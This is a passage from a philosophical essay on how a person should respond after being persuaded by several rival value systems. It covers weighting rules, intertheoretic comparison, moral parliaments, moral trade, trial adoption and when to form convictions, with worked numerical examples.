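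Former adherents of a value system are no longer under its influence, so requiring their approval rules out systems that look good only to the people who hold them. But former adherents judge the system by the values they moved to, just as converts judge by the values they adopted. A man who gave up his tolerance after a burglary might say he used to be naive. People who stopped giving away a tenth of their pay may now call the giving foolish because it was expensive.

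So Walter's reform can fail all five tests, while the gang recruit who worked to lose his squeamishness could pass them all. He got what he wanted and is proud of it. He knows exactly how the older members changed him, and their methods would have worked in any order. Men who left the gang years ago still say those were the best days of their lives. People who think Walter improved and the recruit got worse are thinking of the tenants Walter turned away and the people the gang hurts, not relying on anybody's approval.

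More checks would not necessarily help. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with further copies checking every step. He then wonders why he shouldn't choose a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares choosing these numbers to a game of naming the largest number.

Ana's approval would be stronger evidence that her new values are better if she based it on values that the conversion didn't change. On Minds Almost Meeting, Callard says that she loves buying dresses but also wants room to move in her bedroom, so she can judge the first desire by the second. Walter can likewise judge how he used to treat Samira by a value he already held in October, that people owe thanks to those who help them. By that standard, he treated her shabbily. Ana kept her promises to friends before she met the Stoics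 and still wants to, so she can check whether she has become a better friend or only a calmer one.

As Callard points out, this doesn't settle which value should give way. A woman who wants both dresses and space could buy fewer dresses or put up with less space. A conversion may also leave few of a person's values unchanged. If the Stoic has persuaded Ana that friends matter less than she thought, she can't use her old idea of friendship to judge her new values without deciding whether he was right.

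Bernard Williams, whose view Korsgaard discusses, looked for a standard in human flourishing. He compared a society's values to a place to live and proposed asking whether the people who live there do well. Korsgaard suggests that a society is suffering from its values if, for example, many people kill themselves because they feel worthless. Egoists and altruists could agree that this is a bad sign, but they would agree less about whether a rich man with no close friends is flourishing.

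### A random walk or an arc

Societies also approve of their own values, which may lead them to mistake mere change for progress. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) compares two hypotheses by imagining that a culture's values vary along 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, treating it as a great good, while another puts it at −0.3 because its members think people should favour their own race.

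On the random walk hypothesis, these numbers drift up and down over time without getting better. On the arc of history hypothesis, they move slowly towards the correct ones, with setbacks. If the correct number is +0.8, a culture that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then +0.2.

Anyone who accepts the values of their own time will think them better than earlier values that differ from them, whether or not values have actually improved. Most people today think that the modern rejection of slavery and wars of conquest is progress, while a Spartan would have thought that we had gone wrong. Schwitzgebel notes as a complication that people have always complained about the young.

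A random walk can even look like steady improvement to people looking back. If a value moves up or down by 0.05 each generation, its typical distance (the root mean square) from where it was n generations ago is

0.05 × √n

ignoring the limits of the scale. That makes 0.40 for 64 generations ago, 0.20 for 16 and 0.10 for 4. The past seems to have been getting closer to the present all along, because the present is the point from which people are measuring. Ana would see the same pattern in her diaries if her values had drifted at random since she was fifteen.

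Schwitzgebel proposes telling the hypotheses apart by surveying moral values across many cultures over centuries or millennia. If there is an arc, cultures near certain values should stay near them, and cultures far away should move towards them. Trends in different places should also go in the same direction. If there is only a random walk, no value should be especially hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and go in both directions. One could check, for instance, whether societies that come to value democratic representation tend to keep valuing it.

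Such a survey would need many independent cultures. If ten cultures each had an even chance of moving towards racial equality or away from it, the chance that all ten would move towards it would be 1 in 1,024, but if nine of them copied the tenth, it would be 1 in 2. Researchers would also have to allow for the ends of the scale, because a culture at +0.9 has more room to move down than up, so even random changes would tend to bring extreme cultures back towards the middle. Movement towards +0.8 from both above and below would be much harder to explain by chance.

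A pull of this kind would be evidence against a random walk, but it would not show that the values were correct. François Kammerer pointed out to Schwitzgebel that the two hypotheses aren't the only ones. For example, capitalism might be pushing societies in one direction without making them morally better. Values can also be hard to abandon because the people who hold them punish anyone who tries.

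It would help to know whether people keep a value when it stops being convenient. Suppose a society gives up slavery just as hired labour becomes cheaper. Its members may sincerely believe they have seen the truth, and their grandchildren will agree. It would be better evidence if the society later refused to bring slavery back, even though its members were free to do so and knew it would make them rich again.

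## How far to move after being persuaded

Ana still has to decide how much to change after five people have persuaded her. She could try a simple rule. After each visit,

new values = (1 − a) × old values + a × the values just heard

where a is a number from 0 to 1. If a is 0, she never changes. If a is 1, she adopts each system in turn, and the last speaker takes everything. The table gives the final weights if she hears the adherents in the order listed.

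| Value system | a = 0.3 | a = 1 | a = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concern (her original values) | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Hedonism | 7% | 0% | 17% |
| Egoism | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Stoicism | 15% | 0% | 17% |
| Family and tradition | 21% | 0% | 17% |
| Suffering first | 30% | 100% | 17% |

If a is 0.3, each visit leaves 70% of the weight her earlier values had, so two visits about halve it, even though she moves less than a third of the way each time. The last speaker also ends with four times the weight of the first, only because he came later.

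Shrinking a with each new encounter removes the effect of order. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Brian Tomasik mentions machine-learning algorithms that work this way, and points out that someone estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow should adjust the estimate less with each new sunrise. Ana's six systems then end up with equal weight, whatever order she hears them in. But the weights still depend on whom she hears from. If two of the five visitors had been Stoics, Stoicism would have a third of the weight. If she had invited adherents of twenty different systems, her original values would have 1/21 of the weight, or about 5%, however bad the visitors' arguments were.

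She could count her own experience as k visits, so that a = 1/(k + n) on the nth visit. With k = 5, after five visits her original values keep half the weight and each adherent gets 10%. But it is hard to say whether years of living by equal concern should count as five visits or five hundred.

Averaging works for sunrises because each one is evidence about the same number, but the adherents who talk to Ana may not be giving her evidence about any one thing. If mistaken systems persuade her nearly as often as correct ones, *a* should be close to 0 for every system.

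### Value systems without a common scale

The rule assumes that Ana can add value systems together. She can split a donation by percentages, but it is unclear how she would give 15% weight to the Stoic's denial that pain is bad. To combine the systems in general, she needs to know how good each option is according to each system, in units she can compare.

Suppose she scores three uses of her donation by two of the systems.

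| Use of the donation | Equal concern | Family and tradition |
|---|---|---|
| All to malaria treatment | 10 | 1 |
| All to her parents | 1 | 10 |
| Split between them | 8 | 8 |

If equal concern has 60% of the weight and family 40%, the totals are

malaria: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

parents: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6

split: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 = 8

and she should split the money. Now multiply every number in the family column by ten. The defender of tradition would rank the options as before, and the gaps between them would have the same proportions, so the new numbers describe his values just as well. But the totals become 10 for malaria, 40.6 for her parents and 36.8 for the split, and her parents get everything.

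*Moral Uncertainty* calls this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Killing one person to save fifty is wrong under a theory of rights, while refusing to do it is wrong under utilitarianism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake. Some theories may only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it probably makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is bigger.

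Systems that forbid trade-offs cause worse trouble. In one of the book's cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which favours lying, and gives 1% to a view on which lying is never permissible. If he assigns lying a value of minus infinity on that view, the 1% outweighs everything else. If he also gives a tiny weight to a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, both options have an expected value of minus infinity and he cannot compare them. Ana would face the same kind of problem if she gave any weight to a Stoic's view that no amount of comfort could make up for one dishonest act.

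MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that infinities cause the same difficulty in ordinary decisions, such as those of anyone who thinks there might be an infinitely good heaven. They also suggest treating theories with absolute prohibitions as only ranking the options, and using the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking and weights the points by confidence in the theory. Doug could then lie. This works for choosing actions, but Doug still wouldn't know how much a lie matters compared with a life, which someone trying to form a single mixed set of values would want to know.

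### Hedging

Ana could instead read the percentages as degrees of confidence and leave her values unsettled. Where theories share a scale, *Moral Uncertainty* recommends choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(option) = Σ C(T) · CW(option, T)

C(T) is Ana's confidence in theory T, and CW measures how strong her reasons for the option are if T is true. The arithmetic is the same as for a mixture of values, but when Ana hedges, she treats hedonism as a hypothesis that she can drop if she later finds a fatal flaw in it.

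Hedging is most convincing when it requires no sacrifice. In an example from the book, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She doubts that animal welfare matters morally but thinks it might. She should order the risotto because it is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't. She doesn't need a common scale for comparing the two moral views to decide this.

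*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an invented character, Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has 40% confidence that only human welfare counts, which would make the pie the right choice. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts both, and 20% to a ban on pork. If she follows the theory she thinks likeliest, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. But a great deal is at stake if a view that condemns pork or clams is right, whereas if only human welfare counts, she would lose only a little pleasure by skipping the pie. Newberry and Ord think that weighing the stakes would probably lead her to the curry, although it is the dish least likely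 to be permissible.

They would reach the same dish with a moral parliament, a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Bostrom (2009) called this metaphor "a bit under-determined". In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon realize this, but we can assume that the imaginary delegates never do.

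Suppose Ana's parliament has 60 delegates for equal concern and 40 for family. If neither group compromises, the lottery is worth 6.4 to the first group by its own scores, and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 to the second. Splitting the donation is worth 8 to each, so both groups prefer it. If the family scores are ten times larger, the second group compares 46 with 80 and still agrees to split. The parliament therefore avoids the problem of scale, and a theory cannot gain seats by having higher scores for everything.

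Newberry and Ord think another advantage of the parliament is that it can choose compromises that expected choiceworthiness rules out. If the split scored only 5 on both systems, it would never have the highest total, whatever weights Ana used. But with 50 delegates on each side, the lottery would be worth 5.5 to both sides, so the delegates would accept the split only if they disliked gambling.

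The parliament can also go round in circles. Suppose three views have a third of the seats each.

1. The first prefers malaria treatment to her parents, and her parents to pain relief for the dying.
2. The second prefers her parents to pain relief, and pain relief to malaria treatment.
3. The third prefers pain relief to malaria treatment, and malaria treatment to her parents.

In votes on two options at a time, malaria treatment beats Ana's parents, her parents beat pain relief, and pain relief beats malaria treatment, each by two to one. Ana could avoid this cycle by putting every decision of her life to a single vote, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for decisions where it seems appropriate, but don't say when it may repeal its decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) develop the idea using bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic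 Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

Hedging gives Ana a way to decide what to do with her money this year without changing who she is. It makes most sense if there is something for her to be uncertain about. If no value system is true, and nothing about her determines which one she would accept on reflection, her 60% is not confidence in anything. She could still use a parliament to cope with being torn, but further evidence would not necessarily change how many seats each system gets.

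### Compromise without conversion

Disagreement with the adherents might give Ana a reason to cooperate with them, whether or not it gives her a reason to agree. Tomasik distinguishes moving towards other people's values from keeping one's own and valuing agreement only because it makes compromise easier. He likes compromise, but its terms depend on power, and animals have power only through humans who sympathize with them. He accepts that a compromise weighted by power may be the best result available, but he refuses to conclude that might makes right.

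*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) shows how people can gain by cooperating while they still disagree. In its example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering. Paul eats meat, thinks animals don't matter morally, and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, and either can end it at any time.

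Trade can even work between direct opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. They could both give to Oxfam instead. If each believes their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each will think the opposing donation cancels half of theirs, so the two donations together do only as much good as $500 to their own side. Oxfam would get $2,000, so they should trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

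Ana could help at the traditionalist's church lunches in return for a donation to her malaria charity. She could pay the egoist to pack bed nets, and neither of them would have to change their values.

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked roughly 4,300 Americans whether they would accept such deals over party politics or abortion, in two survey experiments before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities were open to them, but people with stronger views were less willing. Respondents' main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at bargaining with their beliefs. Agreeing to a deal in a survey is easier than giving money, so the results are better evidence that people don't find the idea repugnant than that they would trade.

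People also have to protect themselves from bad bargains. According to Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, threats and extortion could cancel the gains from trade. If the egoist learned how much Ana cares about strangers, he might threaten to harm some unless she paid him.

Pelc points out that each party to a moral trade would still prefer the other to share its beliefs. Trade suits people who know what they want but disagree with each other. Ana can use it to get along with the adherents, but she can't tell which deals are good until she knows how much her parents matter compared with strangers.

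### Trying out a value system

Ana might adopt a system such as Stoicism for a limited time and review the trial, much as Victoria and Paul ask each other once a year how they are keeping up. She would find out how living by the system affects her, which she could not learn by hedging.

A trial limits the damage only if she is likely to want to go back. Her donations would treat 500 people over ten years, so a year as an egoist would cost 50 of them their treatment if she then returned to her old values. But if there is an 80% chance that she won't want to return, the expected cost is

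0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 50 = 410

which is not much better than converting outright. Besides paying a year's donation in advance, as she might before reading the novel, she could ask a friend to hold a list, written beforehand, of what would count as failure. But the egoist she had become could ignore the list.

Some value systems also can't be tested fairly this way. A trial works better for Stoic exercises than for loyalty. Someone who keeps family customs for six months while checking whether they are worth keeping is not living as a defender of tradition does.

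### How long to stay open

Lukas Gloor describes a range of ways to reflect on one's values. At the conservative end, people guard their opinions against change, which turns them into convictions. At the extreme, they have decided everything and have no use for further reflection. At the open-minded end, people try to learn as much as they can without favouring any view.

Gloor thinks neither complete conservatism nor complete open-mindedness suits most people. The first keeps them from benefiting from a discovery that would change how they think, and the second keeps them from ever reaching a conclusion, because reflection ends only when a person starts to hold some things fixed. Gloor thinks no single moment for doing this is right for everyone, because moral realism is probably false and people's ideal values are not simply there to be discovered. If realism were true, the right time would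 be when one could see the right answer. Reflecting for longer also involves decisions about whom to ask and what to read next, which may still feel arbitrary however much people learn.

He thinks Ana has a good reason to wait before committing if she expects to find that she has misunderstood the options. Other people's different basic intuitions are a poor reason to wait if she takes the difference alone to mean that she can't trust her own. He also thinks a person may reasonably commit early if they understand the rival views well enough to pass for a believer in them, or if a value matters too much to them to risk losing it through drift. Thinking that they can't be wrong about their own values is a bad reason to commit.

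Ana doesn't have to be equally open to persuasion on every question. She can treat it as settled that she should help an injured child and remain open about how to weigh her mother's interests against a stranger's.

One reader asked Gloor how anyone could form a conviction when a persuasive argument might come along tomorrow. The reader could think only of blocking out such arguments, which seemed dangerous. Gloor answered that a conviction needs little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people who are wrong about this too often should become less confident. On this view, people can have convictions and still listen to opposing arguments. But Ana, who has changed her mind five times in about fifteen weeks, should hold few convictions for now.

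### The wager on convergence

There is an argument for staying as open as possible. If careful reflection would lead everyone to the same values, Ana could miss them by committing early. If it wouldn't, all the outcomes are equally good and she loses nothing by waiting. So she should act as if reflection would lead everyone to the same values, even if she thinks this unlikely.

Gloor replies that people who already have convictions do have something to lose. To see why, let r be the chance that reflection converges, G what Ana would gain by finding the shared answer, and L what she would lose, by her present values, if reflection led her away from a conviction and there was no shared answer to find. Staying open is the better bet only if

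r × G > (1 − r) × L

The wager assumes that L is zero, so any chance of convergence is enough to justify staying open. But if r = 0.2, G = 100 and L = 50, staying open has an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 40.

Gloor compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner may realize that sprinters are fit in a different way and that neither body is the ideal one. The runner has no reason to stop training for marathons, but someone who hasn't chosen a sport loses little by trying both. Similarly, the wager is a good argument for Ana to keep thinking about her mother and the stranger, where she has no firm view to lose, but a bad one for risking her concern for the injured child.

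A moral realist could object that, under this reply, losing a false conviction counts as a real loss. The objection is fair if realism is true, but the loss L arises only when there is no shared answer.

### Choosing

Joe Carlsmith also concludes that people can't rely on discovering all their values. Suppose Ana defines the good as whatever she would believe to be good if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, she asks whether family comes first. By her definition, the answer depends on what she now believes, but she is waiting for the answer before she forms a belief. She can settle the question only by deciding whether to put family first.

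Carlsmith grants that theories based on desires may avoid this circle, since desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them. More broadly, he argues that Ana still has to decide how to respond to facts about what she would value under various conditions. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow such a self. Ana can likewise treat her better-informed selves and the five adherents as advisers, and defer to each as much as she thinks wise.

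He admits that he cannot fully explain how such a choice could be more than arbitrary. It at least differs from taking one of two identical tins off a shelf, because the person choosing is not indifferent.

Letting Ana simply decide that strangers matter seems to permit dogmatism, because a bigot could then decide that they don't and stop listening. But both are limited in what they can decide. A bigot who thinks all immigrants are thieves is mistaken whatever he chooses to value, and he can also be wrong about what his own values require.

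*Moral Uncertainty* gives three reasons for humility: ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the research it cites, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. These arguments are strongest if there are moral truths to be wrong about, but the book also suggests a check that doesn't depend on such truths. If someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism and supports egalitarianism a year later, they were probably overconfident. The same check applies to a bigot who is sure he will never change his mind, because he could turn out to be wrong about what he will believe later.

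Gloor adds that people who choose their own goals must still decide how to treat those with other goals. Someone can care deeply about a cause and still refuse to lie or cheat for it, much as people with strong political views can accept an election result. He suspects that moral realists are more prone to fanaticism because they may think anyone with different goals is making a mistake. He offers no measurements to support this, and many people have believed in moral truth and still been tolerant.

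None of this would stop a slave owner who knew the facts, had heard the objections, correctly predicted that he would never change his mind, and felt no duty to respect the people he owned. Like Street's consistent Caligula, he may not be making a mistake by his own standards, though others can condemn and fight him. A realist can say he is mistaken, but the slave owner may also be a realist and be just as sure that he is right.
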